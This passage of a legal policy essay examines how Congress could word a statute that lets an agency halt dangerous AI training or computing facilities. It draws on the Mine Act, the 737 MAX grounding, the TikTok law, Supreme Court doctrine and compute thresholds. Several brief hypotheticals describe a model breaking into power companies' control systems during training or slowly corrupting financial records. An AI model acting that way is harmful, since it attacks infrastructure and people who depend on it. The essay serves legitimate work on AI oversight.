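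The FAA used this power on March 13, 2019, to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in less than five months had killed 346 people. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), banned the planes from flying in the United States but allowed those already in the air to land. The FAA rescinded it on November 18, 2020, after 616 days. An ordinary safety directive then replaced it for planes already registered in the United States (FAA, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020).

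In the 2024 TikTok statute, Congress made most of the decision itself. The law makes it unlawful to provide app store or hosting services in the United States to "distribute, maintain, or update" an app controlled by a foreign adversary. Congress named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave them 270 days before the ban took effect, and exempted the app if a sale ended Chinese control. For the law to cover another company's app, the President must first determine that the company poses a significant threat to national security.

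| | Mine Act | Aviation power | TikTok statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An inspector | The FAA Administrator | Congress for TikTok, the President for other apps |
| Trigger | "Imminent danger" | An emergency "related to safety in air commerce" | Control by a foreign adversary, plus a presidential determination for apps that Congress did not name |
| What stops | Presence in the dangerous area | Whatever the order covers | App store and hosting services |
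| When it ends | When the danger and its causes are gone | When the FAA rescinds the order | When a sale ends foreign control |
| Review | A commission, then the courts | A federal appeals court | The D.C. Circuit only |

TikTok's history comes close to an experiment on the effect of statutory text. In 2020, federal courts blocked restrictions on the app because they exceeded the President's powers under IEEPA. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a new statute against a free speech challenge. The app was the same and the government's concerns were similar, but this time nobody could argue that Congress had not authorized the ban. The comparison is imperfect because the government had also gathered much more evidence by then.

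Congress can rarely act this way against a training run, so it has to delegate the power to respond to a sudden danger. More than four years passed between the first order against TikTok and the date the statutory ban took effect, and the 270-day grace period alone could outlast a training run. A ban also depends on the executive to enforce it. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a sale closed in January 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), although the statute allowed only one extension of up to 90 days.

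### Why the broad aviation power works

The aviation provision seems to contradict the advice that Congress should name the power to halt, because the FAA grounded an entire type of aircraft for 20 months under its broad wording. "Is of the opinion" gives the Administrator about as much discretion as "deems necessary" gives the Secretary in the invented statute, and "orders" is hardly more specific than "measures".

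One reason is that the provision is broad only about the means the agency may use. The emergency must concern air safety, which is central to the agency's work. The U.S. Code directs the Administrator to "promote safe flight of civil aircraft". The FAA also certifies each type of aircraft before airlines may fly it, so grounding a type temporarily withdraws a permission the FAA gave. The vaccine rule for health workers similarly built on a role that the agency that issued it already had.

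The FAA's emergency power also has a long record. Congress enacted it in 1958, and the agency grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after battery fires, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). A company would struggle to argue that the FAA had discovered a new power in an old law.

Still, the 737 MAX order was an easy case. Boeing recommended suspending flights, and European and other regulators had already grounded the plane, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The parties with the most money at stake therefore had little reason to challenge the FAA's authority. If a manufacturer fought a grounding as hard as TikTok fought the government, a court would examine the statute's wording more closely.

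The original 1958 text was also narrower, requiring emergency orders to be "just and reasonable" and "essential in the interest of safety in air commerce". A later revision dropped these phrases as surplus, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The government could not assume that a court would accept the shorter version in a new law for a new agency.

General statutory language can therefore support a halt if the agency regulates a narrow field and has stopped activity in that field before. An agency with power over AI computing would at first have no such record, and its field would be broad because almost every industry uses computing. Its statute should explicitly authorize halts, at least until the agency has spent years conducting inspections and issuing smaller orders.

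### The verb and the object

The phrase "order the operator to cease" meets two court tests. A judge looking for the best reading under *Loper Bright* could hardly read "cease" to exclude stopping, and the same word gives the clear authorization that the major questions doctrine requires. "Take measures" covers milder steps and methods that nobody has invented yet, but opponents could argue that Congress meant only the milder steps. "Regulate" and "restrict" have a similar weakness, because both can mean setting conditions on an activity that continues. In the *West Virginia* footnote, the Court distinguished standards for running a power plant from a power to close it.

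The drafter also has to choose between "may" and "shall". A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger "shall" issue the order, so Congress has decided what follows from the finding. That makes the delegation smaller and easier to defend. But evidence about AI models is often ambiguous, and a duty to halt could make officials reluctant to record a danger, so "may" is probably better for a first statute.

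A halt order could apply to a facility, a training run, a model or a service. Closing a facility is the easiest to verify but costs the most. A halt to training works only if inspectors can see the computing records. An order covering a model applies at any site, which matters because developers save copies during training and can resume from one elsewhere. Suspending a service does not affect a model still in training.

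What an agency should halt depends on where the danger is, so a statute should offer more than one option and require the agency to choose the one that matches the danger. A mismatch between the danger and what was halted hurt the government in the Empire Wind case.

The statute should also identify who must obey. A mine has an operator, but one company may own a data center while another trains models there. An order to the owner alone would not stop the developer from moving the training run elsewhere, while an order to the developer alone would not give inspectors access to the building. The TikTok statute addresses a similar problem by binding suppliers, including hosting companies that provide "storage and computing resources". A halt statute could bind both the facility's operator and the model's developer.

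Finally, the order needs a penalty that grows with the violation. The FAA could fine airlines for each flight. The TikTok statute allows up to $5,000 for each affected American user, which for 170 million users comes to

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion.

The natural unit for penalties under a halt order is the accelerator-hour, or one chip running for one hour. The example site could rent out each chip for $3 an hour, so a penalty below that rate might cost the company less than obeying.

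### The trigger and the evidence

"Serious national security risk" is a flexible trigger, but the meanings of both "serious" and "national security" are open to dispute. The Mine Act's trigger is easier to defend because its definition specifies how likely the harm must be, what kind of harm counts, and that it could happen before anyone corrects the problem. A court can check each element, and a future Secretary cannot use the power against just any development in computing.

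The Mine Act's definition of imminent danger needs some adapting for AI. Gas in a mine can explode while people are working there, but a model may do no harm until months after its training ends. A company could argue that the training therefore posed no imminent danger. That argument would be sound if the company could simply withhold the finished model, but not if the model was already breaking into outside computer systems during training. The drafter should define the harm broadly enough to include attacks on critical infrastructure, which might not kill anyone immediately.

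A compute threshold is the simplest trigger to apply, since nobody needs expert testimony to establish that a site performs 10^20 operations a second. But size is a poor measure of danger, and a halt based on size alone would stop many harmless training runs. A threshold is more useful for deciding which facilities the law covers, with a separate finding of danger required before any halt. The statute would also need to address how an agency may revise the threshold.

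The statute should also specify how certain the agency must be. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it had not established why the two planes crashed, but it had wreckage and satellite data that pointed to "the possibility of a shared cause". The words "could reasonably be expected" similarly allow an agency to act on incomplete evidence, whereas a requirement to prove that a disaster will occur would make the power useless.

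A statute that requires the Secretary to "find" the danger is safer in court than one that lets the Secretary "deem" a halt necessary. "Deems" gives the Secretary some protection from second-guessing by judges, but the eviction ban and the student loan plan both lost in court despite similar language. Requiring a finding adds little to the government's burden, because courts review technical findings leniently and the APA already demands an explanation. The finding also shows the company what it has to answer. The Mine Act and aviation law both require the order to set out its factual basis, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic barely gave one.

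A halt statute needs a separate rule for secret evidence. In the TikTok case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied only on the public record and did not consider the government's classified filings. Justice Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". For apps that Congress did not name, the TikTok statute requires a public report describing the specific danger, with a classified annex. A halt statute could similarly require an unclassified summary in every order.

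### Scope, duration and lesser measures

Limiting the scope of a halt order addresses the Supreme Court's concern in the eviction and power plant cases about what else an agency could do under the same statutory words. The Mine Act confines an order to the dangerous area. The FAA's order covered one family of aircraft and allowed special permits for flights without passengers, such as those to a storage base or for testing. An order halting AI computing could likewise cover one training run and allow the company to save the model's current state, keep the cooling on and let investigators test the model.

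None of the three laws sets a maximum length for a halt, so a short deadline is not legally necessary, but it does narrow the claimed power. Justice Kagan, in her opinion in the tariff case, pointed to time limits as one way Congress normally confines a drastic power. A deadline also makes the agency re-examine the evidence. But with 30-day orders, the FAA would have had to renew the 737 MAX grounding 20 times.

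Another drawback of very short orders is that they can expire before a judge rules, as the timing of the offshore wind rulings suggests. A good compromise is to let a first 30-day order take effect immediately but allow renewal only after a hearing and a new finding. A cap on the total length would limit the power further, but the danger might outlast the cap.

Requiring the agency to try a lesser measure first protects a halt order from the objection that defeated the CDC's cruise rules, that the agency had ignored less restrictive options. In the TikTok case, Justice Gorsuch called the remedy "dramatic" but gave some weight to the years the government had spent exploring alternatives. The Mine Act includes lesser measures, such as separate orders for violations that cause no imminent danger (U.S. Code, *30 USC 814*).

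If Congress requires the agency to exhaust every alternative, however, the company can always propose another. The test should instead be whether any lesser measure would work in time. The statute must also let the agency order those measures, or a halt may be its only option.

### The example statute rewritten

With the choices above, the operative clause of the invented statute could become:

> (a) If the Secretary finds that training or running a model at an AI computing facility presents an imminent danger, the Secretary may order the operator of the facility and the developer of the model to stop that activity there and not to continue it elsewhere. If no narrower order would end the danger, the Secretary may order the operator to stop all computing at the facility.
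>
> (b) "Imminent danger" means a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or to disable critical infrastructure, before anyone can correct it.
>
> (c) The Secretary shall first order the operator or developer to correct the danger by a measure short of a halt, unless the Secretary finds that no such measure would work in time.
>
> (d) An order under subsection (a) shall identify the activity and the facility, describe the evidence, and include an unclassified summary of any classified evidence.
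>
> (e) The order takes effect immediately. It ends after 30 days, or earlier if the Secretary finds that the danger is over. The Secretary may renew it for up to 30 days at a time, after making a new finding and offering the operator and developer a hearing.
>
> (f) The Secretary may inspect the facility and its computing records to verify compliance.

A complete law would also define "AI computing facility" and set penalties. The clause does not exclude the APA, so a company could still ask a court to postpone the order.

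| Test | "Such measures as the Secretary deems necessary" | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Best reading | A stop is arguably a "measure" | The text names a stop |
| Signs of a major question | Strong, since few limits confine the power | Still present, though the trigger and scope confine it |
| Clear authorization | Probably missing for Justice Gorsuch, uncertain for Justice Barrett | Present |
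| National security exception | The Secretary might need it | The Secretary does not need it |
| Order or rule | The company can argue that a halt is a rule | The text provides for an order about one facility |
| Reasoned decision | The Secretary must work out what to explain | The statute lists what the order must contain |

The new clause still meets the first step of the major questions test, because a power to stop any large AI facility is important however Congress phrases it. The clause succeeds at the second step because the government can point to the words "cease that activity" and "cease all computing".

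Suppose that a model being trained at the example site has repeatedly broken into power companies' control systems, and the developer can stop the break-ins only by ending the run. The Secretary would probably win under the new clause. All six justices who apply the major questions doctrine to domestic matters would have the express language they look for. Justice Gorsuch has also objected to Congress handing over its legislative power, but in his *Gundy* dissent he accepted laws that, like the new clause, set a rule and leave the executive to find the fact that triggers it. Justice Thomas might still vote against the order, since he thinks Congress cannot delegate some powers over private property at all.

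If the Secretary fears only that the finished model will help criminals, the new clause would probably not authorize a training halt, because the company could prevent the harm by withholding the model. The old clause at least gave the Secretary an argument for halting training. The rewritten statute therefore supports fewer halts, but the Secretary has a much better chance of defending those it does support.

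Even a perfectly clear statute would face three constitutional objections. Under due process, a company can demand notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it, though in an emergency this may come only after the order takes effect. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. A company could also claim that a halt takes its property without compensation, although the owners of the closed gold mines lost that argument in 1958. The third objection, free speech, is the least settled. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow a licensing system with adequate safeguards. In the TikTok case, the Court only assumed that the First Amendment applied and stressed that its ruling was narrow. The D.C. Circuit had rejected all the constitutional challenges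 to that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. But a ban based on what a model can write would be harder to separate from the content of speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

### Wording that only seems to grant the power

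A bill can appear to create a halt power without doing so. One common mistake is to put the power inside a reporting law. Suppose a statute requires developers to file safety reports and lets the Secretary "take appropriate action" if a report is inadequate. The government could argue that this includes stopping the training run, but the surrounding provisions all concern paperwork, so a judge would more naturally think of a fine or an order to file a better report. The majority in *West Virginia* was suspicious of large powers in minor provisions, so a halt power should have its own section and a heading that names it.

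A catch-all after a list of milder measures may also fail to cover a halt, because a court can limit it to measures like those listed, as the eviction case showed. Adding "orders to cease training" to the list solves this. In the rewritten clause, the milder measures in subsection (c) don't narrow the power to halt, because subsection (a) grants it separately.

Findings and statements of purpose are also a weak basis for a power to halt. Congress began the Mine Act by declaring an "urgent need to provide more effective means and measures" to prevent deaths in mines (MSHA, *Federal Mine Safety & Health Act of 1977*, 1977), but an inspector's power to close a mine comes from section 107, not from that sentence. A finding that "the United States must be able to stop dangerous training" would not authorize anything without an operative clause, though it would help a judge interpret an unclear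 one, particularly a judge who reads delegations in context, as Justice Barrett does.

Committee reports carry a different risk. *House Report 118-417* stated that "current law does not address" foreign control of apps like TikTok, and so helped show why the new statute was necessary. If a committee wrote the same about AI halts and its bill then failed, a company could quote the report against any agency that tried to use an older law.

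Once Congress has passed a statute with a careful trigger and a 30-day limit, a court may doubt that the President can impose a longer halt under a vaguer law. A clause preserving other federal powers, like the one in the TikTok statute, would keep those powers available but would not make them any clearer.

### What precision costs

The more exactly Congress describes a danger, the more likely other dangers are to fall outside the text. The rewritten clause would not cover a model that slowly corrupts financial records, unless the corruption disabled critical infrastructure. It would also be a poor fit for a training run spread across hundreds of small sites, none large enough to count as an AI computing facility. If the government found either danger, it would have to ask Congress for new authority or rely on one of the older statutes.

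Justice Kagan made this point in her *West Virginia* dissent. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) argues that it might also be nearly impossible to pass a law that explicitly resolves every major question. Its writers had served at the FCC and helped negotiate the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Justice Scalia called that act a "model of ambiguity", and they thought its vague passages were essential to winning the votes.

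The TikTok statute shows that this view is too pessimistic about a single, well-defined power. Seven months after the article appeared, Congress approved the ban by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. But opposing a foreign adversary is easier than restricting an American industry, so AI legislation might still need some of the vagueness that Brookings describes.

Congress can limit this drawback by spelling out only the most drastic power and leaving the rest general. A clause could authorize "such measures as are necessary to end the danger, including an order to cease training or all computing at a facility". This makes the power to halt explicit, while the general phrase still covers milder steps that nobody has thought of. Courts have worried most about drastic powers that rest on vague words, and under this clause only the milder powers would rest on them.

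That version makes the response flexible but not the trigger. For dangers that develop slowly, Congress could copy § 817(b) of the Mine Act, which covers conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology cannot correct. Before halting work, the government must give the operator notice, investigate and offer a public hearing. An AI statute could add a similar process, with a broader trigger and more procedure. The Secretary could then stop an unusual but slow-moving danger after a hearing, and would need to meet the narrow definition only to act immediately.

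## Letting an agency update definitions and thresholds

A statute for halting AI computing facilities has to define which facilities it covers, and a numerical threshold does this most clearly. But a threshold that suits the technology when Congress votes may cover the wrong facilities two years later, and since *Loper Bright* an agency cannot fix that by reinterpreting the statute. Congress therefore has to decide in advance who may change the threshold and on what grounds.

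### How quickly a threshold ages

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, developers could match it two years later with about

10^26 ÷ 6^2 = 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

The rate is very uncertain. When Ho and colleagues looked directly for newer models that matched older ones, they found yearly savings of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but they considered this method quite unreliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year. Even at that rate, an unchanged threshold would be nine times too high after two years. With estimates this far apart, Congress would take a risk by writing a fixed yearly reduction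 into the law.

The problem already exists with Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A statute with 10^26 as its only test would have missed them. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it might still have caught the company's largest models.

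According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had already fallen outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But 10^25 would also become outdated, since a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year.

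### Whether a facility measure ages better

A law about facilities can set its threshold in operations per second or megawatts instead of the total operations in a training run. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature, for example, defines a "computing cluster" as a set of machines that can train AI, is linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and has a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Because the definition uses the theoretical maximum, an owner cannot avoid it by running the chips slowly.

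A facility measure is a good way to find the leading developers. They need computing for experiments, many training runs and serving users, so a company can keep each model under 10^26 operations and still depend on enormous sites. With chips like those at the example site, New Carlisle could perform about 7 × 10^20 operations a second, well above the threshold in the Massachusetts bill.

The same measure works badly for finding everyone who can repeat the leaders' results. If the computing needed for a given model falls 36-fold in two years, a site 36 times smaller can train it in the same time. A developer would need about 2,800 accelerators and 4 megawatts instead of the example site's 100,000 accelerators and 150 megawatts. backslashN worries that this is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. The worry is justified if the threshold never changes. *Mechanisms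 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored computing has to expand or start out large.

The same paper estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so after two years a site that performs 10^20 operations a second costs about 59 percent as much. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover cheaper sites, but much too slowly to offset a 36-fold fall.

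Power draw is easier to check from outside, since an inspector can measure it at the grid connection. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a site just under a power limit can become more capable each time its owner replaces the chips, without ever exceeding the limit. A power limit also covers data centers that have nothing to do with AI.

A threshold can also come to cover too much. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform each second. Commercially available computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to protect the American computer industry. The unit itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).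 Better chips can make a threshold cover harmless machines, and better algorithms can make it miss dangerous ones, so an agency needs the power to raise or lower the number and, at some point, to change the unit.

### Four ways to allow change

| Method | Who makes the change | Main weakness | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express power to define a term | The agency | May give the agency too much freedom | Does the definition stay within the limits Congress set, and did the agency explain it? |
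| Number that the agency adjusts by stated factors | The agency, within a range | Ties the agency to one unit | Is the new number within the range, and did the agency consider each factor? |
| Number that Congress must reconfirm | Congress | Congress may miss the deadline | Does the facility exceed the number? |
| Capability test | Whoever evaluates the model | Hard to measure, especially before training ends | Do the test results support the finding? |

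For the first method, Congress could write:

> The Secretary shall define "AI computing facility" by regulation, and may revise the definition, so that it covers facilities where a person could train or run a model capable of causing an imminent danger. The definition may use computing capacity, electric power, model capabilities, or any combination of these.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so the judge would ask only whether the definition stayed within the first sentence and whether the Secretary gave good reasons for it. A definition that covered every office with a server room would fail, because nobody could train a dangerous model there. In the overtime pay cases, courts held that the same words allowed a moderate salary test but not an extreme one, which suggests how a court would enforce that limit.

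The second sentence of the clause addresses a problem that *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates with a hypothetical licensing law. In its example, Congress lets BIS set the "technical conditions" that make a model a frontier model, and BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents a kind of AI that needs little computing, and BIS adds a capability test to cover it. A court inclined against regulation might see this as a new and expanded licensing regime, treat it as a major question, and hold that a general power to define was not clear enough to support it. A company would struggle to make that argument if the statute itself listed capabilities as a permitted basis for the definition.

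The second method starts with a number in the statute:

> "AI computing facility" means a set of connected machines that can perform at least 10^20 operations a second and can train or run AI models. The Secretary shall review this number every year. The Secretary may by regulation raise it, or lower it to no less than 10^18, after considering (1) advances in algorithms and hardware, (2) the capabilities of models trained at facilities of different sizes, and (3) the burden on facilities that pose little danger.

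A court would have less to decide here, because it is easy to check whether the new number is at least 10^18. The company's best argument would be that the Secretary ignored one of the three factors or explained the choice badly. But the same floor would eventually end the Secretary's power to lower the number. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and the Secretary kept pace, the number would reach the floor after about two years and seven months. The law would then cover sites with about 1,000 accelerators, and any further cut would need a new statute.

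A drafter who copies this method should check whether the agency can lower the number as well as raise it. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Section 3(f) lets a Commerce Department official "increase" that number, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, among other factors. Those advances are a reason to lower the number, but a judge could hardly read "increase" to include a reduction. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the official's rulemaking power as "narrow". Allowing only increases protects small developers as computing gets cheaper, but the bill would miss a growing number of capable models each year.

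Both of these methods depend on rulemaking, which is slow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If an update took a year, a threshold based on the evidence at the start could be six times too high when it took effect. Congress can speed up the process by setting a deadline, shortening the comment period or exempting updates from White House review. Public comments catch mistakes, so a sensible compromise is to let an urgent update take effect at once and require the agency to take comments afterwards.

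Under the third method, Congress itself reconfirms or replaces the number every few years. This is the safest method in court because the agency claims no power to change anything. Walker argues more broadly in *Revisiting Delegation and Time* that Congress should have to reauthorize statutes regularly. Presidents use old statutes in ways that neither the Congress that passed them nor the current one would approve, and regular reauthorization lets Congress correct this, along with any misreadings by judges since *Loper Bright*.

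The Defense Production Act lapsed for weeks in late 2025 because Congress missed the deadline to renew it, so a drafter should specify what happens if Congress does nothing. Keeping the old number in force is safer than letting the law expire, though the number will become more outdated. Congress also cannot let one chamber alone approve or reject the agency's number. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can override an agency's decision only by passing a law through both chambers and presenting it to the President.

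A capability test can still cover powerful models when better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train them. A May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. The final version dropped this capability test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The May version would have covered more models as algorithms improved, while the final version would have covered fewer as computing got cheaper.

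Capabilities are difficult to measure, however, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers can usually test a model only after training it, which is too late for an order to stop the training. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, is available earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A statute that relied on loss alone could therefore miss a large part of what makes a model dangerous.

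If the statute sets a capability test of "similar performance" but does not authorize the Secretary to decide which models meet it, a company can argue that the phrase raises a question of law for the judge.

The European Union's AI Act combines these methods. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model based on other evidence and can amend the threshold. An American halt statute could do the same, with an adjustable number as the main test and capabilities as an alternative. Covering too many facilities would be acceptable if a halt also required a finding of imminent danger, as in the rewritten clause. A harmless site above the number would have to admit inspectors but would not be shut down.

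### Telling courts to defer

Congress could also try to restore deference. Bullock thinks it could probably enact Chevron deference for all agencies but notes that earlier attempts mostly failed. His narrower proposal is to put a clause in individual laws that directs courts to accept a named agency's reasonable reading of named provisions. For a halt statute, it might read:

> Notwithstanding section 706 of title 5, a court shall uphold the Secretary's reasonable interpretation of the term "AI computing facility".

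The reference to section 706 matters because, under the APA, a later statute can change that Act's rules on judicial review only if it does so expressly.

Congress can arguably require courts to defer to an agency's legal interpretations, because *Loper Bright* interpreted a statute and Congress may make exceptions to its own statutes. Congress already tells judges how strictly to review an agency's findings of fact. In 2010 it also addressed deference on legal questions, directing courts to treat the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as if it alone administered the consumer finance laws. That provision is weak support, though, because it adjusted deference that courts already gave.

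The opposing argument rests on Article III of the Constitution, which gives the judicial power to the courts. The *Loper Bright* majority began its reasoning there and quoted *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court declared it the judiciary's duty "to say what the law is". Justice Thomas went further in a concurrence, writing that Chevron deference violated the separation of powers because it made judges give up their independent judgment. If he is right, Congress cannot restore that deference by statute.

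The Loper Bright majority did not decide whether Congress can require courts to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and a narrow deference clause would have a reasonable chance of surviving. Its defenders could point out that Congress may let the Secretary define a term outright, which has nearly the same effect. But that is also the best reason not to rely on a deference clause. When the Secretary has the power to define a term, the Secretary makes a policy choice and the judge enforces its limits, whereas a deference clause may make the judge endorse a reading the judge considers wrong, which is what Justice Thomas objects to. A cautious drafter would grant the power to define and put any deference clause in a separate provision, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest intact.

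On the day of the *Loper Bright* decision, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, recommended that Congress expressly delegate authority to adjust AI policy to a "technically literate AI safety regulator." Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in *Supreme Court’s Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024) that AI changes too quickly for Congress to pass a new law each time. He suggested using the language in section 6(g) of the group's model bill. That bill would create a new federal agency with emergency powers and a system for monitoring AI hardware, according to the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

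Green-Lowe is right that *Loper Bright* leaves Congress free to delegate this authority clearly. But a general power to adjust policy is much wider than a power to define one term, and the wider the power, the more a court will look for guidance in the statute on how to use it. Congress would do better to list the definitions and numbers that the regulator may change.

### The outer limit on delegation

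Congress may not give away its legislative power, even in a clearly written statute. The Supreme Court enforces this rule, the nondelegation doctrine, by asking whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court said Congress must make clear "the general policy" the agency must pursue and "the boundaries" of its authority. Another part of the test is whether courts and the public can tell if the agency has followed the law, as a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog points out.

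*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the FCC sets the rate. The challengers argued that these payments are taxes and that Congress therefore had to cap the amount the FCC could raise. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected the demand for a numerical limit. She read the statute's call for "sufficient" funding to bar the FCC from raising less or more than the programs need. By the same reasoning, a halt statute can leave its threshold to the Secretary if it states the threshold's purpose.

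The test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. One of them, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, is a concern because it involved a power similar to a halt power. The law let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. The Court held the delegation invalid because Congress had not said when he should use the ban and had not required him to make any findings first.

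How much guidance Congress must give an agency also depends on how much power the statute grants. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Congress "need not provide any direction" on how to define a minor technical term but must give "substantial guidance" on tasks that could affect the national economy. The definition of "AI computing facility" might look like a technical detail if the law only required reports, but it needs more guidance from Congress if the law allows closures, because it then determines whose business the government can stop.

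Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented in *Consumers' Research*. He would replace the intelligible principle test with a stricter rule, under which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies only fill in details or find facts. The adjustable number above fits his view better than the open power to define, because Congress has chosen the unit, the starting point, the floor and the factors. He might still object that lowering the number a hundredfold is a policy decision. His view had three votes in 2025, two short of a majority. Chief Justice Roberts had joined his dissent in *Gundy* in 2019 but sided with Justice Kagan in 2025. Justice Gorsuch found "room for optimism" in the decision, which Feldman (2025) describes as an attempt to present a defeat favorably.

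### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* gave Justice Gorsuch a new argument. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025 without claiming the inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance that the statute required for removal. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction violates the separation of powers. It held that the President must be able to remove officials who exercise his executive power at will, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had upheld the FTC's independence. The Court did not decide how far the rule extends to bodies such as the Tax Court.

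Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to call for stronger enforcement of the limits on delegation, according to Mayer Brown (2026). IPI's *The Gorsuch Warning on Slaughter* explains the reasoning. For decades Congress gave broad powers to agencies it believed were independent. The President now effectively holds those powers, and Congress might have delegated less or written narrower laws if it had expected this.

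The argument is strongest for existing agencies and for proposals to put AI under an independent commission. Congress can no longer count on a commission to set thresholds free of the President's control. The argument is weaker for the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President could always fire, and for any statute passed after June 2026, since Congress now knows who will control the power. It still gives Congress a practical reason to draft carefully. A President could press the Secretary to set a threshold just low enough to catch a company that had criticized him, or just high enough to spare a friendly one. Either move would be easier to challenge if the statute listed the factors the Secretary must consider and required a published explanation.

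*Slaughter* also removes one objection to broad delegations. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Kavanaugh, in *Consumers' Research*, left open whether he would view a delegation differently if an independent agency held the power, a concern that now applies to few agencies.

It is uncertain whether the decision will change any votes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026) suggests that perhaps all six conservative justices are becoming more skeptical of broad delegations, but that a revival of the nondelegation doctrine "remains to be seen". Justice Gorsuch wrote his concurrence alone, and three members of the *Slaughter* majority had joined Justice Kagan in *Consumers' Research* the year before. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, rejects Gorsuch's remedy but agrees with him that broad delegations on emergencies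 and national security invite abuse. An AI halt power would fall into both categories.

### Clear authorization that is still too broad

The major questions doctrine and the nondelegation doctrine ask different things of a statute. Under the first, a judge asks whether Congress gave the agency the power. Under the second, the judge asks whether Congress was allowed to give it. A drafter who thinks only about the first might write:

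> The Secretary may order any AI computing facility, as the Secretary defines that term, to cease operation for as long as the Secretary chooses.

This clause passes the major questions test because it clearly authorizes a shutdown. But Congress has not said on what grounds the Secretary may act, required any finding or set any limit, much as in *Panama Refining*. More explicit wording would not fix this. Adding "including permanent closure of every such facility" would make the authorization clearer, but it would also make the lack of guidance more serious.

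The invented statute in the example order probably contains an intelligible principle, since it identifies a danger and courts have accepted vaguer guidance. But it is much less likely to count as clear authorization for a halt.

A judge who finds a clause too broad can read it narrowly instead of striking it down. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research* observes that Justice Kagan eased the constitutional concern by reading the FCC's powers more narrowly than the dissent did. A court could similarly read the unlimited clause to allow halts only for dangers mentioned elsewhere in the statute. The government would then win the constitutional argument, but the court might still set aside the order if the Secretary had acted against some other danger.

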